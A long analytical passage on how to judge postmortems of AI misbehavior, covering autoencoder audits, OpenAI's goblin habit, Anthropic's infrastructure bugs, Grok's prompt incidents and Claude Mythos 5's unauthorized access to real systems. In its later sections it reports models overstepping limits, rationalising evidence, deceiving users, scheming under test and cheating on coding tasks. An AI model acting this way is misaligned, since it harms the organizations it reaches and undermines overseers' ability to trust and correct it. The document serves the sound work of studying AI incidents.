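If these probabilities were 95% and 5%, the odds would rise 19-fold. But errors in translated data may be common in large multilingual datasets, and if a search would succeed 60% of the time anyway, the odds would rise only 1.6-fold. The researchers do not report in the main text how many malformed examples they found or how common such errors are. Still, the match was quite specific, which suggests a ratio closer to 19 than to 1.6.

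The direct test would be to retrain the model without the malformed examples. Neither the main text nor the system card's section on language switching reports such a test. The malformed data is still the most probable explanation, but without that test, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it accounts for all of the language switching.

### Choosing suspects and testing them

In this case the autoencoder was used to suggest a possible cause, and a tool can do that well even if most of its claims are false. But the later test of that cause must not depend on the tool. If someone chose training examples by an unreliable method, and retraining without them removed a behavior while removing other examples did not, those examples would still be a cause. Goodfire used a probe to choose preference data to remove from OLMo 2 7B's training, and the drop in harmful compliance after retraining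 did not depend on the probe being right.

A tool's choices can also fail the test. After finding features that steered models into misalignment, Vetter and colleagues looked for their origin. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features. The top documents seemed convincing because they were full of villains, domination and manipulation. The researchers then turned documents for three of the features into prompts and responses, preserving the human-written content, and fine-tuned models on them. No model became misaligned while remaining coherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

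Vetter and colleagues got a different result when GPT-4o-mini wrote new prompts and responses inspired by the same documents. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B on these produced misaligned answers 10.42% of the time, with much less incoherence. A control using randomly chosen documents and the same process produced 3.96%. The subject matter therefore contributed to the misalignment, but the documents in their original form were not enough to cause it. The web documents may still have played a role in pretraining, since fine-tuning a finished model on a thousand documents is very different from including them among billions of others. The documents also came from a public corpus that stood in for the models' undisclosed data. A direct test would add or remove such documents during pretraining, which they could not afford to do.

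Even a successful test applies only to the data the tool picked. Suppose two datasets cause language switching and a tool finds one of them. Retraining without that dataset might reduce the rate of switching from 10% to 6%. That result would be sound, but it wouldn't explain the remaining 6%.

Using such results to score auditing methods biases the scores. If one tool suggested every cause in the reference standard, that tool can never be penalized for missing a cause. Another tool that correctly identified the second dataset might even be penalized for it. Researchers can reduce this bias by drawing candidate causes from several sources, including some that involve no auditing tool, such as developers' records or a random sample of the data.

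### Checking an instrument without a standard

Auditors need an instrument before they have anything to check it against, and scientists once had the same problem with thermometers, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To learn whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they had to know the true temperature, which required a reliable thermometer. Mercury, alcohol and air thermometers agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water because their makers had calibrated them there, but they disagreed in between.

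In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers containing air at different densities agreed closely. This did not prove that air thermometers were correct, but it was a good reason to prefer them. Chang calls the broader process "epistemic iteration". People used their own sense of hot and cold to develop crude instruments, and eventually trusted better instruments enough to correct their senses. On this view, some circularity at the start is harmless if later steps can expose earlier mistakes.

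Natural language autoencoders do badly on a version of Regnault's test. Zhang and Turner trained two of them on the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training normally begins with examples in which Claude guesses what the model is representing, but for the second autoencoder they told Claude to make its guesses false. The reconstruction scores were almost the same, 0.70 and 0.68, yet 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims were true of the text, compared with only 0.7% of the second's. Deliberately false examples are a harsh test, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is far more accurate than either. Training also removed some kinds of nonsense. When Claude ended every guess by demanding the destruction of Carthage, the demand disappeared within the first 12% of the reinforcement learning. Still, very different descriptions can earn nearly the same score, so we can't use the score to decide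 which of them to believe.

The philosopher William Wimsatt suggested another solution in the essay *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). We have good reason to believe in something we can detect by several independent methods, because they are unlikely to all go wrong in the same way. Wimsatt also warned about "pseudo-robustness", when methods agree because they share a flaw. His example was a set of mathematical models that all seemed to show that natural selection between groups of organisms is weak. The biologist Michael Wade had found that the models shared assumptions that made it look weak. By Wimsatt's standard, the "Russia" feature adds less support in the language-switching case than the malformed data does, because it came from the same activations as the original reading.

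The sociologist Harry Collins was less optimistic. In *Changing Order* (1985), he studied the dispute over Joseph Weber's claim around 1970 that he had detected gravitational waves. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. They couldn't tell whose detector worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they couldn't know that without a working detector. Collins called this the "experimenter's regress". Weber's critics tried to escape it by feeding artificial pulses into the detectors, and their analysis method picked up the pulses better than his did. Weber replied that real waves might not resemble the pulses.

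In auditing, planted behaviors serve the same purpose as artificial pulses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent a natural language autoencoder and had it audit the model with the hidden objective from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. The agent could find the objective without access to the training data. This is evidence for the method because the objective was known independently of the autoencoder.

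But Weber's objection partly applies here too. Minder and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. The differences between these models' activations and those of the original models revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even on the first few words of unrelated web pages. An AI agent given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only send prompts. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. These results support Sheshadri and colleagues' warning about relying on narrow, planted behaviors.

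Null baselines partly avoid the regress because they provide a case with a known answer even when the true cause is unknown. Kriegeskorte and colleagues' random numbers were one such baseline. Weber accidentally provided another when he reported that his detector and another laboratory's had picked up the same events. He had confused two time zones, so the recordings were about four hours apart and no real wave could have caused the matches. Vetter and colleagues built a null baseline for steering by taking 50 random features per model from the same pool as their chosen ones. In the three models for which they give averages, the random features' best rates of coherent misalignment averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for the chosen features. Steering with just any feature clearly does not produce comparable misalignment. However, a null baseline can only reveal that a method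 finds something where there is nothing to find, and doesn't show which of two explanations is right when both outperform it.

Collins also described a case in which the regress did not arise. Physicists building a new type of laser did not argue about whether it worked, because a working one could vaporize concrete. Retraining offers auditors a similar test, since people who disagree about autoencoders can still count how often a retrained model answers English prompts in Russian.

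## What developers' postmortems show

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in early 2026, people noticed that ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, pants2 wondered what in post-training could have led ChatGPT to use the word three times in four messages of one chat. One commenter guessed that the word was a watermark. Another pointed out that engineers already talk about "gremlins in the machine" and suggested that the model had learned a compact metaphor for messy systems. These guesses were reasonable, but people who could see only their own chats could not test them.

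A developer has much more evidence to work with. Its *reward logs* record how each response scored during reinforcement learning, and its records of the *data mixture* show which datasets went into each training stage and in what proportions. Intermediate checkpoints show when a behavior appeared, and usage figures show which product features it appears in. OpenAI used most of these in its postmortem on the goblins. But the developer also decides what to publish, and may have commercial reasons to prefer one account to another.

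Even with full access, a developer can mistake a correlation for a cause, so it helps to sort the evidence in a postmortem into three kinds. In an association, two things occur together. A mechanism is a process by which one could produce the other. In an intervention, someone changes one and observes what happens to the other.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The association with the launch is weak evidence about the cause, because a new release changes many things at once. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so both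 words may still have been very rare after the increase.

Mentions of goblins became more common again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they clustered in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's preset personalities. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

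This association is very strong, but it does not prove causation. A news article, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, presented it as causal, reporting that Nerdy "drove" 66.7% of the mentions. Some of the difference could come from the users, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more about fantasy games. Some probably came from the personality's system prompt, which told the model to be playful and to treat the world as complex and strange. OpenAI considered the prompt a partial explanation.

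Because mentions of goblins seemed to increase from one model to the next, OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other responses to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score responses with the creature words higher.

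This is the most important finding in the postmortem because it supplies a mechanism. A reward that favors goblins should produce more of them. But OpenAI doesn't report how large the preference was or how many datasets it examined. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If each dataset were an independent coin flip, a reward with no preference would be positive in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time. If Codex had compared 20 such rewards, the chance of at least one reaching 16 would be nearly one in four. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found the same selection problem in brain imaging. However, the reward that stood out belonged to the personality that the usage figures had already pointed to, which would be very unlikely if the result were only noise.

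The comparison also doesn't separate the word "goblin" from playfulness in general. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favored that playfulness rather than the word. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in each response and scoring it again, but it does not report doing so. Training would favor goblins in either case, but the difference matters more for prevention, because another reward for playfulness could bring them back.

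OpenAI also had to explain the one-third of goblin mentions that came from outside Nerdy, where the reward did not apply. It tracked how often the words appeared during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred beyond the Nerdy prompt. Transfer would produce this association over time, but so would anything else in training that encouraged creature metaphors under every prompt.

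Finally, OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This supports a second mechanism, in which one model's responses become the next model's training examples. However, any large dataset will contain some uses of these words, and OpenAI does not report how many it found or how many it would have expected. Its staff do seem to have considered context, since they added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tics but decided that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

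### What the fixes can and cannot show

OpenAI made several changes in response but reports usage figures for the effect of only one. In mid-March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This intervention tested the effect of the personality and its prompt. The personality accounted for two-thirds of the mentions, so retiring it would probably have reduced them even if the reward had played no part.

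For later training, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. Because it made these changes at once, nobody will be able to tell which one was responsible if goblins disappear from later models. The filter alone might be enough, because it removes creature words regardless of where they came from.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy from the comparison. By then, the habit therefore did not require the Nerdy prompt. This is consistent with the idea that the habit was passed on through fine-tuning data, but also with other explanations. When employees noticed the goblins in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them unless they were clearly relevant. It also published a command that removes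 the instruction, so anyone can compare the model's behavior with and without it, though this tests only the instruction's effect.

OpenAI does not report two training runs that differ only in the Nerdy reward, so the link between the reward and the goblins is inferred from associations and a plausible mechanism.

### Other explanations for the goblins

The most obvious rival explanation is that the model picked up the habit from the internet. *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a post on the blog Ace Linguist, reports a search of the blogger's own chat history that found "gremlin" in a GPT-4o response from November 2024 and "goblin" in March 2025. ChatGPT's Nerd personality, as OpenAI first called it, arrived with GPT-5 in August 2025, according to Fortune (2025). A reward for that personality is very unlikely to have caused the use of "gremlin" nine months earlier. OpenAI acknowledges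 that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1.

Ace Linguist suspects that the model picked up "gremlin" and "goblin" from text on Tumblr and Reddit, where people jokingly call themselves gremlins and goblins. OpenAI reportedly made deals for data from both sites in 2024. The author admits that this explanation is a guess, and one person's chats cannot show how common the words were overall.

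OpenAI replies to this kind of explanation that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly instead of clustering in the Nerdy personality. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this reasonable but not enough, since internet culture can supply the vocabulary. People also use slang more in some settings than in others. In Ace Linguist's experience, the creatures appeared in casual conversation but never in Codex, which the author always addressed in an authoritative tone. A habit learned from Tumblr should also show up most in a personality told to be playful.

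The two explanations mostly account for different facts. A reward only rescales the probability that a response already has, so it can't produce a goblin metaphor that the model had no chance of writing. Earlier training may explain why the model used goblins rather than some other creature, and the Nerdy reward may explain why it used them much more often in 2026 than in 2025.

A harder problem for OpenAI's account is the rise outside Nerdy. OpenAI also published a chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 in each personality:

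| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

These changes are far from proportional, although the rates with and without the Nerdy prompt rose almost in parallel during training. The training rates come from samples taken during training, while the table compares released models answering real users, but OpenAI's text does not explain why the patterns differ. The habit could have transferred mainly to personalities that resemble Nerdy, or GPT-5.4 could have become more inclined to creature metaphors for some other reason, with playful prompts making this more apparent.

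An outside experiment suggests that a habit trained under one system prompt can spread to others, but does not always do so. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small open models on responses that always mentioned goblins, using a different fixed system prompt for each model. When that prompt was "Playful Mentor", which resembles Nerdy, the habit mostly stayed under it, with goblins 61.9 percentage points more common than under other prompts. When the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained this way mentioned goblins 60.1% of the time under that prompt and 50.5% of the time under others.

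Earlier training also affected how far a habit spread. The researchers first taught a model to mention goblins without any system prompt, then taught it sycophancy under various other prompts. The gap between the training prompt and the others was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training.

Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI applied its reward in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues found broad transfer in the one behavior they trained with reinforcement learning. A model that learned to cheat on coding problems under a "Programmer" prompt cheated 49.8% of the time under that prompt and 53.6% of the time under a prompt that prohibited cheating. Their models were far smaller than OpenAI's, and they studied cheating rather than a verbal tic, but the result makes OpenAI's account of transfer more plausible.

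The Nerdy reward very likely made goblins more common under the Nerdy prompt. It probably also contributed to their spread elsewhere, but the published evidence does not show how much of that increase it caused. So if the case is used as a reference standard, an auditor who names the Nerdy reward should get credit, and one who names casual internet text should not automatically lose marks. The case would also be a poor test of an auditing method that compares high- and low-scoring responses as Codex did, because much of the answer came from that comparison.

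### Faults that engineers can switch off

Developers can be much more certain about causes outside the model's parameters. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's responses had gotten worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run Claude.

| Fault | Began | Effect | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
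| Requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | August 5 | Affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% at the peak on August 31 | Corrected the routing, starting September 4 |
| Misconfigured servers gave unlikely tokens a high probability | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English responses, and errors in code | Reversed the change on September 2 |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most probable token | Late August | Worse output from Haiku 3.5, and probably from some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Reversed the change between September 4 and 12, then replaced the faulty operation |

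None of these faults changed the models themselves, so engineers could run the same model with and without a fault. The second and third faults did not affect people who used Claude through other companies' platforms, which gave Anthropic a comparison group.

The second fault could have misled an auditor. Thai characters in an English response look rather like the language switching in Claude Opus 4.6, which probably came from malformed training data. An auditor who searched the training data for the cause of the Thai characters might well have found some badly translated examples and settled on them as a plausible but wrong explanation.

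A fault can be hard to diagnose even when engineers can switch it off. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a problem with dropped tokens. They removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause, but removing it exposed the deeper compiler bug. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic never managed to reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution, so the evidence that the bug affected that model is weaker than for Haiku 3.5.

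Anthropic also claimed more broadly that users' problems came from "infrastructure bugs alone". Switching a fault on and off can show that it did harm, but can't rule out other causes. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic recorded on September 12 that it saw no ongoing issues. That supports the claim, but Anthropic admitted that its standard evaluations had missed the original problems, and privacy controls had limited which conversations even its own engineers could examine.

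Prompt lines are also easy to test one at a time, because removing one requires no training. In April 2026, while investigating complaints about its coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic removed individual lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with a new instruction to keep responses short. Weeks of earlier testing had found no problem. The drop was small and appeared on only one of several evaluations, so chance could have played some part, though seeing it in both models makes that less likely. The goblin case lacks a test like this, in which engineers changed one suspected cause and left the rest alone.

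### Two explanations from the Claude Opus 4 system card

Causes in training data are harder to test, and the Claude Opus 4 system card gives two such explanations. One is the omission of a fine-tuning dataset, which Anthropic partly blamed for early versions' compliance with harmful system prompts. The evidence for a mechanism is good, since the model failed in exactly the situation the dataset covered.

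Anthropic also compared the model before and after its fixes. In one evaluation, system prompts asked Claude to deceive users, for instance by selling sham medical products through an advice app. Early versions of the model almost always complied, while the final version complied about as rarely as previous Claude models. But the fixes included "several different types of interventions" in fine-tuning, and Anthropic does not report a version whose only change was adding the missing dataset. The comparison therefore shows that the fixes worked as a group, but not how much of the problem the omission had caused.

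Fortune (2025) gives the dataset's omission more weight than the system card does, reporting that the company had largely solved the problem by restoring the dataset.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that an early version of the model schemed and deceived at very high rates, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic thought this was largely due to the same problem, the version's deference to harmful system prompts. Apollo's prompts often told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", so the explanation is sensible. However, Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It concluded from its own similar scenarios that the final model behaved much like other released models.

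In the other explanation, Anthropic traced an early checkpoint's mentions of the fictional company "Jones Foods" to experiment transcripts in the pretraining data. Again, it does not report retraining without the suspected text. It ran several small experiments, but these tested whether the transcripts had affected the model's behavior more broadly, which it concluded was very unlikely.

The explanation is still convincing because the behavior was specific. The model could hardly have invented the same fictional company by chance. It mentioned the company most often when prompts used the transcripts' unusual formatting tags or asked about animal welfare, as the original experiment had. In one example it recited secret instructions to protect the company's interests, like those in the experiment. Articles about the experiment could have taught the model the name, but they are less likely to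 have taught it the format. "Goblin", by contrast, is an ordinary word that a model could have learned from almost any text.

Anthropic's fix adds little evidence about the cause. Anthropic trained the model on prompts from the experiment, paired with responses based on the behavior of an older model that had never seen the transcripts. This removed most of the behavior, but it probably would have done so whatever the cause. Anthropic also began adding machine-readable markers to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can exclude them from future pretraining data.

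### A checklist for reading a postmortem

- Did the suspected cause come before the behavior? Users' own records can be older than the developer's first sighting, as they were for the goblins.
- Which rival causes did the developer consider, and would they really have produced different evidence? An explanation has not passed a test if its rivals predict the same result.
- Did the developer compare two versions that differ only in the suspected cause? For a fault in the servers or a line in a prompt, this may be cheap. For training data or a reward it usually means another training run, and few postmortems include one.
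- How many things changed when the behavior stopped? In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for a sycophantic GPT-4o update, as Willison (2025) reported, but withdrawing the update reversed all its changes at once.
- What can outsiders check? Counts, base rates and examples are more useful than percentages alone. A developer that cannot publish its data can still discuss the evidence with outside reviewers, as OpenAI did for a different training problem in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer, from a research group that works on AI safety, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

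## Incentives that shape developers' accounts

A postmortem can mislead readers about why a model misbehaved even if every sentence in it is true. The developer chooses which incidents to explain, which level of cause to name, when to stop looking, and what to withhold as secret or legally risky. Customers, regulators and courts will read the result, so the developer has reasons to choose in its own favor. Even an honest developer can publish a misleading account, because an engineer who has found and fixed a fault may see no need to look further.

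Developers' choice of which incidents to explain matters even if each account is sound. OpenAI risked little by explaining its goblins, because they were harmless and funny. Other incidents are more awkward to explain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones. Without a log, outsiders cannot tell how typical the published explanations are. If developers mostly explain faults with simple causes and quick fixes, reference standards built from postmortems will make auditing methods that can find only simple causes look better than they are.

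### xAI's explanations of Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI had to explain the behavior of its chatbot Grok three times in 2025. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's visible reasoning to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Reason (2025) quotes xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin's reply that an employee had "pushed the change without asking" and that xAI had reverted it. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) describes this as publicly blaming one person. But according to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change.

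Babuschkin thus attributed the behavior to an instruction, an employee and a review process, with different evidence for each. Users had seen the instruction themselves, so that part of the account was easy to believe. Nobody outside xAI could check what the employee had asked, or whom they had asked. Knowing about the employee's role was also the least useful for preventing a repeat, because a different employee could have made the same change and the same reviewers could have missed it.

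In May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and acknowledged that someone had bypassed its code review. The company promised more checks on prompt changes.

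The word "unauthorized" means that the change lacked permission, but it doesn't identify who made the change or why. Gizmodo complained that the explanation raised more questions than it answered, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the people involved. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, someone deleted many of the replies, removing some of the evidence, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it explained anything. xAI then posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, which lets people inspect later prompts if the published versions match the ones in use. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change caused a reply in which Grok questioned the Holocaust's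 death toll.

The February and May accounts each describe one person's unapproved change. Together, they suggest a lasting weakness in how xAI controlled its prompts, which is a more important cause than either change.

The July case is more contested. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and traced the posts to an update to the code that feeds instructions to the bot. The update was active for 16 hours, and xAI called this cause "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update introduced "deprecated code" that made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users of X. xAI published the lines it held responsible, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone of the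 post it was answering. It said it had run experiments to find those lines, but did not publish the results.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI deliberately changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI's phrase "deprecated code", by contrast, suggests a leftover that nobody meant to run. Czopek also thinks Grok's training probably played a part. The timing gives xAI's account some support, because the public instruction had been in place for days before July 8, so something else may well have set off the worst posts. But the instruction could still have made Grok more likely to go along with whatever that code fed it.

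The claim of independence from the model has a similar gap. It is true if it means that xAI had not altered the model that week. But xAI published nothing to support the much stronger reading, that any model given those lines would have praised Hitler, though outsiders can try the lines on other models. The fix doesn't settle the question either, because xAI changed many things at once. It removed the code and, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, "refactored the entire system".

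### Anthropic's two accounts of the same incidents

Anthropic explained the same incidents twice and changed its mind, which makes its accounts a rarer kind of evidence. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had given it to them. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that surrounds a model in a test). It argued that the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, that everything they reached was part of a simulation.

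This account already included most of the awkward facts. In it, Anthropic reported that one model had continued after recognizing a real company's system, and that another, Claude Mythos 5, had noticed signs of the real internet and then explained them away. Anthropic published the account only six days after finding the incidents, and based its conclusion on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

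On September 9, Anthropic withdrew that part of its conclusion. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now blamed the models' conduct as well as the misconfiguration, saying the models had been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

Experiments supported the new verdict. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized such evidence at only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about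 45% of the time with or without the added signs. Belief still had some effect, since a blunt statement that the system was on the public internet always stopped the original plan, though in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The misconfiguration remains a true cause. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But the misconfiguration can't explain why Mythos 5 went ahead where another model would have stopped. When other Claude models took over from the same decision point, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to proceed every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. The comparison is rough because each model was continuing another's work for a single turn.

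A separate incident strengthens the case against Mythos 5 because it can't be blamed on a misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model still took unauthorized actions. Anthropic left this incident out of its September assessment and addressed it later, calling the behavior severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). The September statement that Claude had never tried to conceal its actions therefore covered only four incidents. A reader who applied it to Mythos 5 in general would have been misled, since the later assessment found serious dishonesty.

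Anthropic also looked for a cause in training and found no single one. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was legitimately blocked, and one without them. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable. That version had scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. In an unusual admission, Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

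The supporting experiment started from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, that checkpoint averaged about 5.2. The finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and a version given more alignment exercises averaged 2.8. This is good evidence that such exercises help. It doesn't measure the effect of the original decision, because the experiment used a broader set of exercises than the ones Anthropic had dropped. The two versions of Mythos 5 also differed by a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions.

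Outside scrutiny affected which incidents came to light. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed some transcripts. It discovered the gap while gathering material for METR to review, and this led it to a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts.

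### How much an admission is worth

People generally believe statements that hurt the speaker more readily than statements that help. Bayes' rule explains why, since a statement is strong evidence only if the developer would be much more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. The same reasoning applied to the malformed data in the language-switching case.

In an invented example, a company blames a contractor in 80% of cases where the contractor was at fault and in 40% of cases where it was not. Blaming the contractor then doubles the odds that it was at fault, raising an even chance to 67%. The same company admits a training mistake in 35% of cases where one was to blame and in 5% of cases where none was. Admissions are less common, but each one multiplies the odds of a training mistake by seven, raising an even chance to about 88%. It is realistic for admissions to be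 the stronger evidence, since companies seldom have a reason to confess to mistakes they did not make.

The 5% never falls to zero, however damaging the admission, because investigators can sincerely blame the wrong cause. A company might also admit to a small fault to draw attention from a larger one, or disclose an incident because it advertises how powerful its product is. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raises the second possibility about the July disclosure, quoting an analyst who joked that Anthropic was boasting of having broken into three companies.

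Under a related rule, American courts can admit a secondhand statement if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the rule covers only the damaging parts of a confession, not the self-serving parts around them.

Postmortems should be assessed sentence by sentence in the same way. Anthropic's admission that it dropped safety exercises and released the version users would prefer is hard to read as advertising, so it should convince us that the decision happened and that Anthropic's researchers think it mattered. It is weaker evidence of how much the decision mattered, because the researchers could have misjudged that. In the same assessment, Anthropic says that newer models behave better and that current training methods can probably fix the problem.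 Those claims help Anthropic, so the admission doesn't make them more credible, and they depend entirely on the experiments behind them.

### Lawsuits and candor

Honest explanations have become legally riskier. On October 14, 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Florida had sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). That October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, among other things (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands.

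A plaintiff can generally use a company's own published statements against it. US evidence rules stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs, but many courts do not extend that protection to the report explaining why the repair was necessary. A cautious lawyer would therefore let a company announce what it fixed but advise it to say little about the cause. Lawyers can also direct the investigation, which may allow the company to keep the findings confidential.

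However, the same legal pressure also makes false reassurance risky. The states are suing over claims that a product was safe, and the FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A company that blamed a contractor when its own records pointed to the model would risk legal action for deception.

Developers have other reasons to be candid. Users who can see an instruction, as they could in February 2025, will quickly catch a company that denies it. A retraction like Anthropic's is embarrassing, but less so than being contradicted by an outside investigator. Developers also need to know the true cause themselves, because a misdiagnosed fault will probably return in the next model. This incentive is strong, but it gives them a reason to find the cause, not to publish it.

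Legal pressure has not stopped every developer from being candid. Anthropic published its harsher assessment of the UK incident in October, after the FTC's investigation had begun, although one case can't show what it would have written without an investigation. On balance, developers have an incentive to be candid about causes that outsiders could discover anyway, such as a line in a prompt. That incentive is weakest for training data and rewards, which are commercially secret, expensive to test and almost impossible for a user to check.

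### Investigations that separate cause from blame

Aviation dealt with this conflict by giving the two jobs to different institutions. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization's standard for accident investigations, makes preventing accidents their sole objective and rules out assigning blame or liability. It requires the investigating authority to be independent, and it restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements so that pilots and mechanics can speak more freely.

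In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work. It determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but cannot fine an airline or ground its planes. Federal law bars the use of the Board's accident reports in civil suits for damages, though litigants may still use the investigators' factual reports. A court can therefore use those reports to learn what happened to an engine, but must decide for itself who should pay.

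The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates. Manufacturers and airlines supply engineers who understand the aircraft, even though the companies have a stake in the findings. The Board excludes their lawyers and insurers from the investigation and determines the cause itself.

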